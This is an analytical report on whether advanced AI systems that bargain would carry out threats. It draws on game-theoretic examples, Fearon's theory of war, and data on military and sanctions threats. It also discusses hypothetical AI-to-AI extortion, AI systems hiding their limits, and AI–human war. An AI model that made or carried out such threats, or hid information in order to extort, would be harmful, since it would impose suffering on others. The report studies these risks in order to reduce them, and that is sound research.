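# Would advanced AI systems often carry out threats when they bargain?

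## Why rational bargainers might never carry out a threat

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless that party does something. Carrying it out usually harms the threatener too. A state that goes to war over a refused demand loses soldiers and money, and a kidnapper who kills a hostage gives up the ransom. Advanced AI systems may come to bargain with each other over very large resources, for themselves or for the people and governments that run them, and they could make threats much as people do. Researchers disagree about how often such systems would carry out their threats. Some think they almost never would, because both parties can see that an executed threat leaves them worse off than some deal they could have struck. Others think that uncertainty, the need to convince the other side, and hasty commitments would lead even very capable systems to carry out some threats.

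The disagreement matters most to people who study suffering risks, or s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". An agential s-risk is one that some agent brings about on purpose. The agent need not want suffering for its own sake, and may threaten it because the target wants to avoid it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a small-scale example in which one person cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and another does not care at all. The second can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals to extract resources from the first.

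### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. First Alice threatens or stays quiet, then Bob pays or refuses, and finally Alice presses the button or doesn't. Suppose they meet only once, and each knows all these figures and what the other can commit to. Throughout this report, a commitment is a step that binds an agent, or its successor, to a later course of action.

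Suppose Alice can't commit to her threat in advance, and Bob has just refused to pay. Pressing the button would leave her with $9,500 instead of $10,000, and it would gain her nothing because Bob has already made his choice. Bob can work this out before he answers, so he ignores the threat and keeps his money.

If Alice now has a machine that presses the button automatically unless Bob pays her $1,000, and Bob can inspect it, he must choose between keeping $9,000 and keeping nothing. He pays, Alice ends with $11,000, and the machine never presses the button.

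Bob might also have acted first, perhaps by locking his money away so that he cannot pay anyone. If Alice knows this, she makes no threat, because she would have $9,500 if she set up the machine and $10,000 if she left Bob alone.

Nobody presses the button in any of these versions. If anybody did, Alice would have $9,500 and Bob would have nothing, and both would have preferred any deal in which Bob paid less than $10,000. Political scientists ask why intelligent, rational actors would ever end up with one outcome when they all preferred another that was available, and they call this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

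The same range of deals also creates a problem, because nothing in the example makes $1,000 the natural price. With her machine in place, Alice could demand $9,900 and Bob would still pay, since keeping $100 is better than keeping nothing. If Bob has locked his money away, he pays nothing. Each therefore has a strong reason to be the one who commits, because that determines how the money is divided.

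The argument also depends on full information, which lets Alice know for certain whether Bob will pay. Suppose instead that she can only estimate the chance that he will pay, and that her machine will fire if he does not. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making, on average, whenever she puts that chance above one in three. If Bob then refused, the machine would ruin him. Explanations of war usually start with this kind of private information, which one side has about its own strength or willingness to suffer and the other side lacks.

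Counterthreats deter threats, but they also make any threat that someone does carry out more destructive for both sides. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and assumes that Bob is certain to use it if Alice uses hers. Using her button would then cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (he can go into debt). Her possible gain falls from twice her possible loss to two-fifths of it, so the threat is worth making only if she is more than 71 per cent sure that Bob will pay.

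### Extortion, trade and the meaning of a credible threat

In terms of gains and losses, Alice's demand looks just like ordinary bargaining, in which two people negotiate a payment that both prefer to the alternative. Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, roughly what each party would have done if it had simply pursued its own aims. Trade makes both parties better off than the default, while extortion is a threat to make the target worse off than the default in order to gain something. Alice's demand is extortion because she would never spend $500 on ruining Bob if she were simply pursuing her own aims. Retaliation also harms both sides, but an agent retaliates only after the other party has done something harmful or uncooperative. Most people condemn extortion and tolerate proportionate retaliation. Baumann thinks the main reason is practical, since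 the average agent loses from living in a world with extortion and may well gain from living in one where cheats expect a response.

The default is sometimes hard to identify. Some countries punish people who fail to help a stranger in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past, so the law threatens to make that person worse off than the default. This is technically extortion, although nearly everyone benefits from the rule and one could equally call it a trade. Philosophers of coercion have met the same difficulty. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 to compare a proposal with the "normal and expected course of events". On that kind of test, a hard bargain is not a threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of a seller who asks an exorbitant price for a first edition of *On Liberty* from a buyer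 who badly wants it. The seller will withhold the book unless the buyer pays, but the buyer ends up no worse off than before they met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* records Alan Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on the question at issue. When two AI systems divide something that neither yet owns, they may not agree on any baseline, and each may see its own firmness as fair and the other's as extortion.

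A threat is credible if the other party believes it and has good reason to. Alice's threat is credible when her machine backs it, but not when she only states it, because Bob can see that she would lose by carrying it out. A bargainer can know everything about an opponent's tastes and means and still not know whether a threat is credible. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to twenty, faces a seller who knows it, and still announces a firm resolve not to go above sixteen. The seller already has the facts right and only has to work out whether the buyer has really become someone who will not move. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* contrasts threats that need no such preparation with threats that do. Nobody supposed that Churchill had to recalculate whether Britain would resist an invasion of its own beaches. Going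 to war with Germany over an attack on Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and a government has to work to make others believe in a policy.

### Rate, number and harm

The execution rate, the share of threats that threateners carry out, is hard to observe. A bargainer who keeps four promises gives others some reason to trust the fifth. But if a bargainer's first four threats all succeed, it never has to carry them out, so the fifth target learns nothing new about what happens after a refusal. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a commentary on another of Schelling's books, concludes that a reputation for following through on threats is harder to build, because the threatener must sometimes fail to deter and suffer for it, or else visibly invest in its threat. A long record without executed threats could therefore mean either that every threat was a bluff or that every threat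 was serious.

The rate of executed threats is also of little use without knowing how many threats are made and how much harm each would do. In the version where Bob pays, Alice makes one threat and doesn't execute it, so the rate is zero, but Bob still loses $1,000. In the version where Bob has locked his money away, Alice makes no threats, so the rate is undefined. Forethought's two writers also worry about losses like Bob's, because people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to extortion without anyone executing a threat.

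When agents can commit more credibly, they may carry out a smaller share of their threats but a larger number. Clifton points out that more credible commitments could embolden agents to commit to threats more often, causing greater losses overall. In a hypothetical case, if threateners used to make 100 threats and carry out 10, and now make 1,000 and carry out 20, the share carried out has fallen from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but twice as many threats end in harm.

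### The optimistic argument, step by step

The argument for expecting very little suffering from executed threats generalises from the example of Alice and Bob. It needs seven premises, and each is doubtful in at least one case.

| | Premise | Case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out a threat costs the threatener and gains it nothing, so it makes a threat only when it expects the target to give in. | Kidnappers and ransomware groups, who must convince the next victim |
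| 2 | Each side knows the other's strength, aims and willingness to suffer conflict. | Threats between states |
| 3 | A target either gives in to a credible threat or reliably refuses, and nobody threatens a target that reliably refuses. | The ultimatum game, where people refuse unfair offers some of the time |
| 4 | Each side learns of the other's commitments before making its own, so commitments never clash. | Two AI systems with incompatible commitments |
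| 5 | Where a clash or a misjudgement happens anyway, the parties have arranged for the damage to fall on something harmless. | Threats redirected to harmless targets |
| 6 | AI systems will bargain this well by the time they can do great harm. | Language models in simulated crises |
| 7 | If AI systems carry out almost no threats, the few exceptions add up to little suffering. | A future divided among groups with different values |
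| | **Conclusion: suffering from executed threats is negligible.** | |

Premises 1 to 4 reproduce the conditions under which Alice never presses her button. Premise 5 is a backup for cases where those conditions fail. The last two premises extend the result from idealised bargainers to actual AI systems, and from a low rate of carried-out threats to a small total amount of suffering. An optimist about rational bargaining could accept the first five premises and still be wrong to expect little suffering.

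The premises about knowledge and ability have reasonable support. As Clifton notes, AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they want and what they have committed to. One system could give the other copies of itself to examine. Two systems could also commit to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out its terms. States have no comparable methods, and much of the danger in human threats comes from having to guess what the other side wants and has committed to.

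Clifton nevertheless gives three reasons why capable systems might fail to use these tools. Early in a race between several AI systems, a developer that spends time on a more transparent design might put itself at a critical disadvantage. AI systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect another system or design a successor, in which case early systems would be little better than humans at avoiding one. Finally, some facts may be impossible to disclose. If the only way to find out how willing a whole civilisation is to fight is to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power, no short proof could establish the answer. The first two problems are about timing and would weaken as the technology matured, but the third might persist.

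Another weakness of Premise 1 is that some agents might not mind the cost. A spiteful agent counts harm to its rival as a gain, so if Alice were spiteful, her rival's loss would offset part of the $500. Clifton considers it quite unlikely that conflict would cost an agent nothing at all by its own standards, but even milder spite shrinks the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting. Training could encourage such spite if it rewards an AI system for beating others rather than for doing well in absolute terms.

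The button example also assumes that Alice won't demand more after Bob pays. Once she has his $1,000, she has no reason to press the button, because pressing it costs her money. But if they met again, she could demand another $1,000, and Bob might refuse the first demand if he expected the second. He would want her to commit to never coming back. Clifton's list of the causes of war includes a similar problem, the inability to commit credibly to peace. A country that fears a rising neighbour may attack early because the neighbour cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength.

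### Two agents that can read each other's source code

Perfect transparency may not rescue the argument. Baumann finds no obvious solution for threats even in the extreme case, in which Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's source code and simulate each other exactly. By contrast, the prisoner's dilemma has a well-known solution in this case. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program that cooperates if and only if the other program has committed to the same rule can safely cooperate with its twin.

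At first sight there is one. Bob's program never pays, Alice's program reads it and sees that a threat would be pointless, and she leaves him alone. But the opposite story holds together equally well. Alice's program always presses the button after a refusal, Bob's program reads that, and he pays. With the dollar amounts from the example, and Alice's final wealth given first, the possibilities are these:

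| | Bob gives in to a credible threat | Bob never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens and always follows through** | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| **Alice never threatens** | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

The top left and bottom right cells are both stable, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Nobody carries out a threat in either cell. Alice prefers the first and Bob the second, and being able to read each other's code doesn't help them choose between the two. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players want the same improvement and lack only the assurance that the other will cooperate. Here, each player wants the other to adapt, and an opponent can exploit a program that adapts. Each player therefore has some reason to run a program that ignores the other's. If both do so before either has read the other's code, they end up in the top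 right cell, and reading the code afterwards is too late to change the outcome.

Being better at predicting an opponent can even be a disadvantage. If Alice can foresee everything Bob will do but Bob can't predict her at all, Bob can commit to never giving in and be sure that she knows it. Her own commitments can't influence him, because he can't see them. Baumann reports the argument that this favours the weaker predictor, much as moving first would, but he leaves open whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or targets. More intelligent AI systems might therefore understand their opponents better without necessarily carrying out fewer threats.

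### Who is optimistic and who is worried

Many of the optimists favour logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output appears, including in other agents' predictions. They argue that a smart target would refuse any threat made only to extract a concession, and that smart threateners would foresee this and not make such threats. A related idea, which does not depend on any particular decision theory, is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance and cooperation, named this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

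The best-developed worries come from that same organisation and from Baumann. Its researchers accept that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off. But they reply that the people who fought past wars had the same incentive, and that the known causes of conflict between rational people would also apply to rational machines. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill share the concern because they think even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the value of an otherwise good future, but they say they have not looked into the subject closely.

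Several researchers who worry about catastrophic conflict still expect capable agents to avoid it in most cases, and they have produced some of the better evidence for optimism. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise a mathematical result that sufficiently transparent agents have their own incentives to avoid the worst bargaining failures, given certain assumptions about what they believe about each other. They would do this through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt such methods without any special effort by humans, but he does not think this is overwhelmingly likely, because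 an early system or its human overseers might make a crude commitment that rules them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, most of the dispute concerns how likely the various conflicts between such systems are and how large they would be, and it is unlikely to depend on whether such conflict is possible at all.

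## Threats between states, where neither side knows the other's limits

Unlike Alice and Bob, governments that threaten each other usually don't know what the other stands to lose, and some of the wars that follow are executed threats. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) offers an influential answer to the puzzle of why states fight even though war is inefficient. He points out that the puzzle remains even when a state gains more from a war than it spends, because it would have been better off getting the same gains without fighting.

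In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each between $31 and $69. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, as shares of the stake. Both then prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. A stronger army moves this range in its owner's favour but does not eliminate it, because the width depends only on the costs of fighting.

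An explanation of war therefore has to include what stops the two sides from reaching a deal inside the range. Fearon thinks several popular explanations fail to do so. For example, the absence of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from using force, but not why the state prefers force to a less destructive agreement. He finds three reasons why rational governments that act as a single decision-maker would sometimes fight: private information that each side has reasons to misrepresent, an inability to commit to peace, and stakes that nobody can divide. He deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, although he considers the second group very important in practice.

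### A button and an unknown loss

A small change to the button example shows how private information leads to executed threats. Alice still has her automatic machine, but Bob's loss from the button, H, is now equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $10,000. Only Bob knows H. Alice demands d dollars, and pressing the button costs her c. The figures are illustrative.

Bob pays if H is greater than d, because paying is then cheaper than losing H. The chance that he pays is 1 − d/10,000, and the chance that he refuses and the machine fires is d/10,000. Alice's average gain is

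d × (1 − d/10,000) − c × (d/10,000).

A higher demand brings in more money when Bob pays, but he pays less often. The gain is greatest where its slope is zero, which means 1 − 2d/10,000 − c/10,000 = 0. Solving for the demand gives

d = (10,000 − c)/2.

The execution rate is the chance that Bob refuses this demand:

d/10,000 = (1 − c/10,000)/2.

| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | Her best demand | Execution rate | Her average gain |
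|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4,750 | 47.5% | $2,256 |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | 40% | $1,600 |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | 25% | $625 |
| $9,000 | $500 | 5% | $25 |

Alice makes no mistake in any of these rows. She knows how often the machine will fire and accepts it, because a demand so small that nobody would refuse it would earn her almost nothing. Fearon proves a similar result for states. In his model, one state seizes part of a disputed territory and the other decides whether to go to war. Seizing more territory gains the first state more but makes war more likely, and if it would lose little enough by fighting, its best choice always carries some risk of war.

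The rate falls to zero once Alice knows H. If she sees that Bob would lose $6,000, she demands $5,999 and he pays. She doesn't need the exact figure. If c is $500 and she learns only that H is between $5,000 and $10,000, she can demand $5,000 with no real risk of refusal, and a higher demand would lose her more through refusals than it gained. She gambles because Bob might have very little to lose.

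The example is also somewhat reassuring about the harm done, because the most harmful threats succeed and so are not carried out. In the first row, Bob refuses the demand only if he has less than $4,750 to lose, so the executed threats destroy $2,375 of his money on average, compared with an average possible loss of $5,000. If targets refused on principle or had already committed to refusing, the most harmful threats might be carried out too, since even a target with a great deal to lose might refuse.

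### Why Bob cannot simply tell her

Letting Bob tell Alice what he would lose does not solve the problem of her ignorance, because he has a reason to lie. A Bob with $9,000 at stake pays $4,750 if she is ignorant and almost $9,000 if she knows, so he would rather claim that the button hardly bothers him. Every other Bob would claim the same, so Alice has no reason to believe any of them. Fearon proves the same result for his two states. If states can make announcements without penalty and the state making the demand does not choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other side says, and the announcements do not change the risk of war.

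Disagreements about who would win have the same cause. If both states in the $100 example feel sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. But two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so on Fearon's account the disagreement must come from something one of them is hiding. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined it.

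The July 1914 crisis shows the same problem with willingness to fight. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was true, but the German government had already discounted it. Three days earlier, its foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary saw too late that Germany needed a stronger warning.

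Governments can make their statements more believable by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad, or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Such a signal works only if a less determined government would be unwilling to send it. Actions that create a real danger of war meet that condition very well, so a rational state may choose to risk war to be believed, and its signals can make war more likely.

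Fearon himself doubts one part of this account, that secrets about military strength are often decisive. If they were, a government that met unexpected resistance should sometimes conclude that its opponent was stronger than it had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although governments very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from the difficulty of analysing a complicated world than from secrets. More capable AI systems might well make fewer errors of analysis, but they would still have Bob's reasons to hide how much they could bear to lose.

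### Deals that nobody can enforce

Two states can know everything about each other and still fight, if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal. Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. Suppose a disputed province brings in $100 a year, and both states value each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's. Permanent control is then worth $1,000 today. War costs each side $100, and the winner keeps the province for good. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now but only a 30 per cent chance from next year onwards.

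An attack today is worth $400 to the declining state, which is half of $1,000 minus the cost of war. If it waits, its stronger rival will leave it only what it could get by fighting next year, which is $200, or $180 in today's money. Even if the rival also gives up all of this year's income, $100, the declining state ends up with only $280, so it attacks. A permanent even split would have been worth $500 to each state, but the rising state cannot commit to keeping that split once it is strong. The declining state fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

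The disputed object can also make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Bob similarly worried that if he paid Alice, she could come back for another $1,000.

Large advantages from striking first create a similar difficulty. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage often rules out every enforceable deal. More often it narrows the range of deals, which makes problems caused by private information harder to solve.

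Indivisible stakes are the weakest of the three explanations. States can usually divide an issue by paying money, trading concessions elsewhere, taking turns or drawing lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states fail to do this, Fearon suspects the cause is domestic politics more than the nature of the prize. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton illustrates this with two countries that could hold a lottery for a holy site instead of fighting over it. After the draw, the loser would have no reason to hand over the site unless something bound it to the result.

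### What became of the threats that states made

To estimate how often states carry out their threats, researchers have to separate threats that targets obeyed from those that threateners dropped and those they carried out. The most careful record of military threats is Sechser's (2011) *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. States use compellent threats to make a target change something, and deterrent threats to make it leave things as they are. Sechser includes a case only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force. He leaves out threats made during wars, threats against rebel groups, and vague warnings that the target might have misunderstood.

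Sechser finds 210 such threats in 84 years. The target complied in full with 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent. The other 123 include threats that were carried out, threats that lapsed, and cases where the target complied in part. The United States and its allies carried out their threat against Iraq, driving its army out of Kuwait after it refused to leave in 1990. The American threat of force against Iran lapsed after Iran refused to release its American hostages in 1979. Sechser records whether the challenger used force in each case, but his summary gives no total, and some targets may have complied in full only after some fighting. His figures therefore do not give the rate at which threats were carried out.

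Some states that made threats hoped the target would refuse. In July 1914, Austrian leaders made their ultimatum to Serbia harsh enough that Serbia would reject it, which would give them a public justification for war. Sechser keeps such cases because their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight. They are exceptions to the optimists' premise that a party makes a threat only when it expects the target to give in.

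*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which a government restricted, or threatened to restrict, trade, aid or other economic relations in order to change another government's policy. Its compilers found the cases by searching news archives. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60 per cent) and only threatened them in the other 567.

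The 60 per cent is not an execution rate either, because some governments imposed sanctions without threatening them first. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) allows a better estimate. It uses an earlier version of the data, with 842 cases from 1971 to 2000, of which 664 began with a threat and 510 ended in sanctions. If all three totals cover the same cases, 178 sanctions had no prior threat and the other 332 followed one, so governments carried out half of the 664 threats. The paper does not report this figure, which is close to the 47.5 per cent in the button example only by coincidence.

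TIES also gives a rough idea of how many threats senders abandoned. It has 567 cases that never went beyond a threat of sanctions. In 262 of these, the target gave in or negotiated a settlement. In the other 305 or so, the sender backed down, the dispute went nowhere, or the outcome is unknown. The compilers usually treat a threat as finished when no news report has mentioned it for a year, so many of the dropped threats just stopped appearing in the news.

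Another 314 successes came after sanctions had begun, so carrying out the threat often served a purpose. Alice's button destroys Bob's money permanently, which leaves her nothing to bargain with. Sanctions do their damage month by month, and the sender can offer to stop. A threatener can gain by starting this kind of harm, so Premise 1 of the optimistic argument is weaker than the button example suggests. The same would apply to an AI system that could inflict a continuing harm and suspend it at will.

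### Threats that never enter the records

Both datasets leave out most of the situations in which one state could have threatened another. A sensible government doesn't make a threat that is certain to fail, and when a threat is certain to work, the target may give way before anyone makes it. Sechser notes that some of the most important deterrent threats, such as those against invasion, work without being stated. The recorded threats come mostly from cases where the outcome was uncertain, and refusals are more common in those cases.

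This selection may explain why stronger challengers succeeded less often in Sechser's data. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did got full compliance 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons. Targets that would yield to a much stronger country may have done so already, leaving mainly the stubborn ones to threaten. Sechser prefers another explanation, that giving in to a powerful challenger does more damage to the target's reputation. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find a success rate of 30 per cent for nuclear threats of this kind. They expect nuclear strength to affect the outcome of a crisis mainly when the two sides had not taken it into account beforehand.

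The rate also depends on what counts as one threat. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or explodes a nuclear device. The TIES compilers count such a law only when a particular country breaks it, because counting every country that obeys it would vastly overstate how well threats work. It would also bring the execution rate close to zero. By contrast, they count 71 separate cases from a single American campaign between 2000 and 2005, in which the United States threatened countries that would not exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court.

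For these reasons, states could carry out half of their recorded threats but only a very small share of all the threats they could have made, including those that nobody needed to voice. A record of AI threats would be selective too. If two AI systems usually understood each other well, they might voice very few threats, and those few would come from cases where they were still unsure. The share of threats carried out could then stay high even as the number carried out fell.

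It is also uncertain how many of the executed threats in these records result from private information. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) tests a model in which the sender of a threat does not know whether the target is weak or tough. In the model, weak targets sometimes hold out to pass for tough ones, and senders sometimes impose sanctions so that this bluff does not always work. The model predicts that threats will work better when sanctions would cost the sender little. Morgan and Kobayashi find little evidence for this or for the model's other predictions about how each side responds to the other's costs and interests. They conclude that senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other, and they suggest studying sanctions as a form of law enforcement instead.

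Other evidence fits the bargaining account better. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a dataset from the University of Amsterdam, accompanies a study that used alliance ties to measure how uncertain governments were about each other. As uncertainty fell, threats became more effective compared with sanctions already in force, as we would expect if private information matters. But if many governments impose sanctions because a law or a bureaucratic routine requires it, better information would not stop them. Nor would it stop an AI system whose developers had given it a fixed rule for punishing refusals.

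### Whether AI systems would reveal what states conceal

In 2022, Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni extended Fearon's list into a taxonomy of conflict between rational agents. They call an agent rational if it maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the results it foresees, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. They argue informally that the taxonomy is complete, apart from a few implausible cases.

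Four of the causes can operate even when each agent correctly predicts the other's strategy:

- One side has private information and cannot or will not disclose it.
- The agents cannot commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They cannot divide the stake and have no way to hold a binding lottery for it.
- They settle into a bad pattern of behaviour although a better one is available, which the taxonomy treats as unlikely.

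The other two causes arise when agents are wrong about each other's strategies. The agents may aim for different peaceful outcomes and end up in conflict, most seriously when they have made incompatible commitments. Or one may refuse to cooperate because it fears that its opponent will punish cooperation. Fearon's explanations do not include these two causes, because he assumes that states will find a stable settlement if one exists. The taxonomy also does not cover conflict caused by an AI system's miscalculation.

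If AI systems can prove how much they mind conflict, as Clifton thinks they might, that ability alone can be enough to make them reveal it. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the toughest agents first prove that they are tough, since this frees them from demands. Everyone then assumes that an agent that stays silent is weaker, so the next toughest agents also gain by proving how tough they are, and so on.

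In the button example, a partial version of this process is enough to stop Alice's machine from firing. Suppose Bob can prove how much he has at stake before Alice makes her demand, and pressing the button costs her $500. If he has less than $4,750 at stake, he does slightly better by proving it, because Alice then asks for a little less than that amount instead of destroying it all. If he has more at stake, he keeps quiet. Alice can infer from his silence that he has at least $4,750 at stake, so she demands $4,750 and he pays. Bob never refuses, even though he reveals nothing in more than half of cases.

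| | Execution rate | Average amount destroyed | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice can't commit | No credible threats | $0 | $0 |
| Alice can commit, and Bob can't prove his loss | 47.5% | $1,366 | $3,622 |
| Alice can commit, and Bob may prove his loss if he wishes | 0% | $0 | $3,622 |
| Alice can commit and always knows Bob's loss | 0% | $0 | $5,000 |

The amount destroyed includes Alice's cost of pressing the button. From the second row to the third, almost all of the money saved goes to Alice, while Bob does no better on average. If proving his loss costs him anything, or reveals a weakness that she could exploit later, he will keep that loss to himself. He does even worse in the last row. Transparency can stop threats from being carried out while making extortion more profitable, so targets have a reason to resist it.

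Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other side first commits to using them in a particular way. A country whose military strength depends partly on a secret weapon could reveal its strength on condition that both sides replace the war with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning, and that the other side never uses what it learns about the weapon. If two AI systems exchange copies of themselves for inspection, the copies could report back only what a deal requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient outcome available that is stable once they reach it. Bob could likewise reveal his loss only after Alice had committed to asking for well under that amount. The proof does not guarantee that the agents will settle on such an outcome, and they might still disagree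 about how to share the gains from avoiding conflict.

These methods face the three obstacles that Clifton raised: competitive pressure, early AI systems' lack of ability, and the limits of computation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI systems and people. He expects information failures to be especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and they may analyse the same evidence differently from humans. He also expects commitment problems because AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps, which would put humans in the position of the declining state that attacks while it still can. Two AI systems might understand each other better than people understand either of them, but they could still have trouble measuring each other's capabilities, and sudden growth could affect them too.

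The limits of computation could still matter for very advanced systems. A complex civilisation might hand over so much information about its willingness to fight that the other side might be unable to check that it was genuine. Alice's case suggests that a rough estimate would often be good enough, since she stopped gambling once she knew that Bob would lose at least $5,000. She needs only a reliable lower limit on Bob's loss, which may be much easier to establish than an exact figure. A lower limit would not help against an opponent that might really have almost nothing to lose.

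Perfect commitment and disclosure might remove these causes of conflict, but Clifton warns that more credible commitments could still increase losses. He reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished game-theoretic modelling supports this. The table shows one way this could happen. When Alice can't commit, Bob ignores her and nobody loses anything. If she can commit but Bob can't prove his loss, almost half of her threats end in destruction. The rate returns to zero only when Bob can also prove his loss. For AI systems, the danger would be greatest if they learned to commit to threats before they learned to show each other what they could bear to lose.

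## Kidnappers and ransomware groups, who must be believed by the next victim

Without her machine, Alice had no reason to press the button after Bob refused, because he was the only person she would ever threaten. Kidnappers and ransomware groups, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, expect to threaten more people. If Alice did too, and later targets heard that she had ruined Bob, more of them might pay, and the extra payments could be worth more to her than the $500 she lost.

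Suppose she demands $1,000 from each of a long series of people. (The percentages here are invented.) If they know that she always carries out her threats, 80 per cent of them pay. Each target is worth $700 to her on average, which is $800 in payments minus $100 for the one time in five that she spends $500 on the button. If they know that she never carries out her threats, 50 per cent still pay to be safe, and each target is worth $500. Suppose that sparing one person who refuses would destroy her reputation for good. Pressing the button costs her $500 now but earns her an extra $200 from every later target, so she presses it whenever she expects at least three more. Her execution rate settles at 20 per cent, the share of people who refuse even though they know what she will do.

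Premise 1 of the optimistic argument fails here. Alice gains nothing from the people she ruins, but she would earn less over time if she spared them. The 20 per cent depends on her not knowing in advance who will refuse. If she could identify them, she would leave them alone and never have to press the button.

### The problem of the last target

Every finite series has a last target, and Alice has no reason to punish that person. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this problem with a chain store that has branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it would share the market, and the rival knows this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter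 anyone, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so the chain never fights, even though one would expect it to fight the first few rivals to frighten the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a rival that had watched the chain fight in every earlier town would have to expect it to share the market in its own.

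Economists call this the chain-store paradox, and a very small doubt is enough to remove it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose the rivals think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys price wars. If a rival would gain $50 when the chain shares the market and lose $50 when it fights, the rival enters only if it thinks a fight is no more likely than peace. A chain that enjoys fighting always fights, so whenever a fight happens that rivals thought had at most an even chance, the probability that the chain is this kind at least doubles. Ten doublings would take one in a thousand above 100%, which is impossible, so at most ten rivals can find entry worth the risk, however many towns there are. These are the last ten, and all the earlier ones stay out because even a chain that hates price wars would fight them to keep its reputation.

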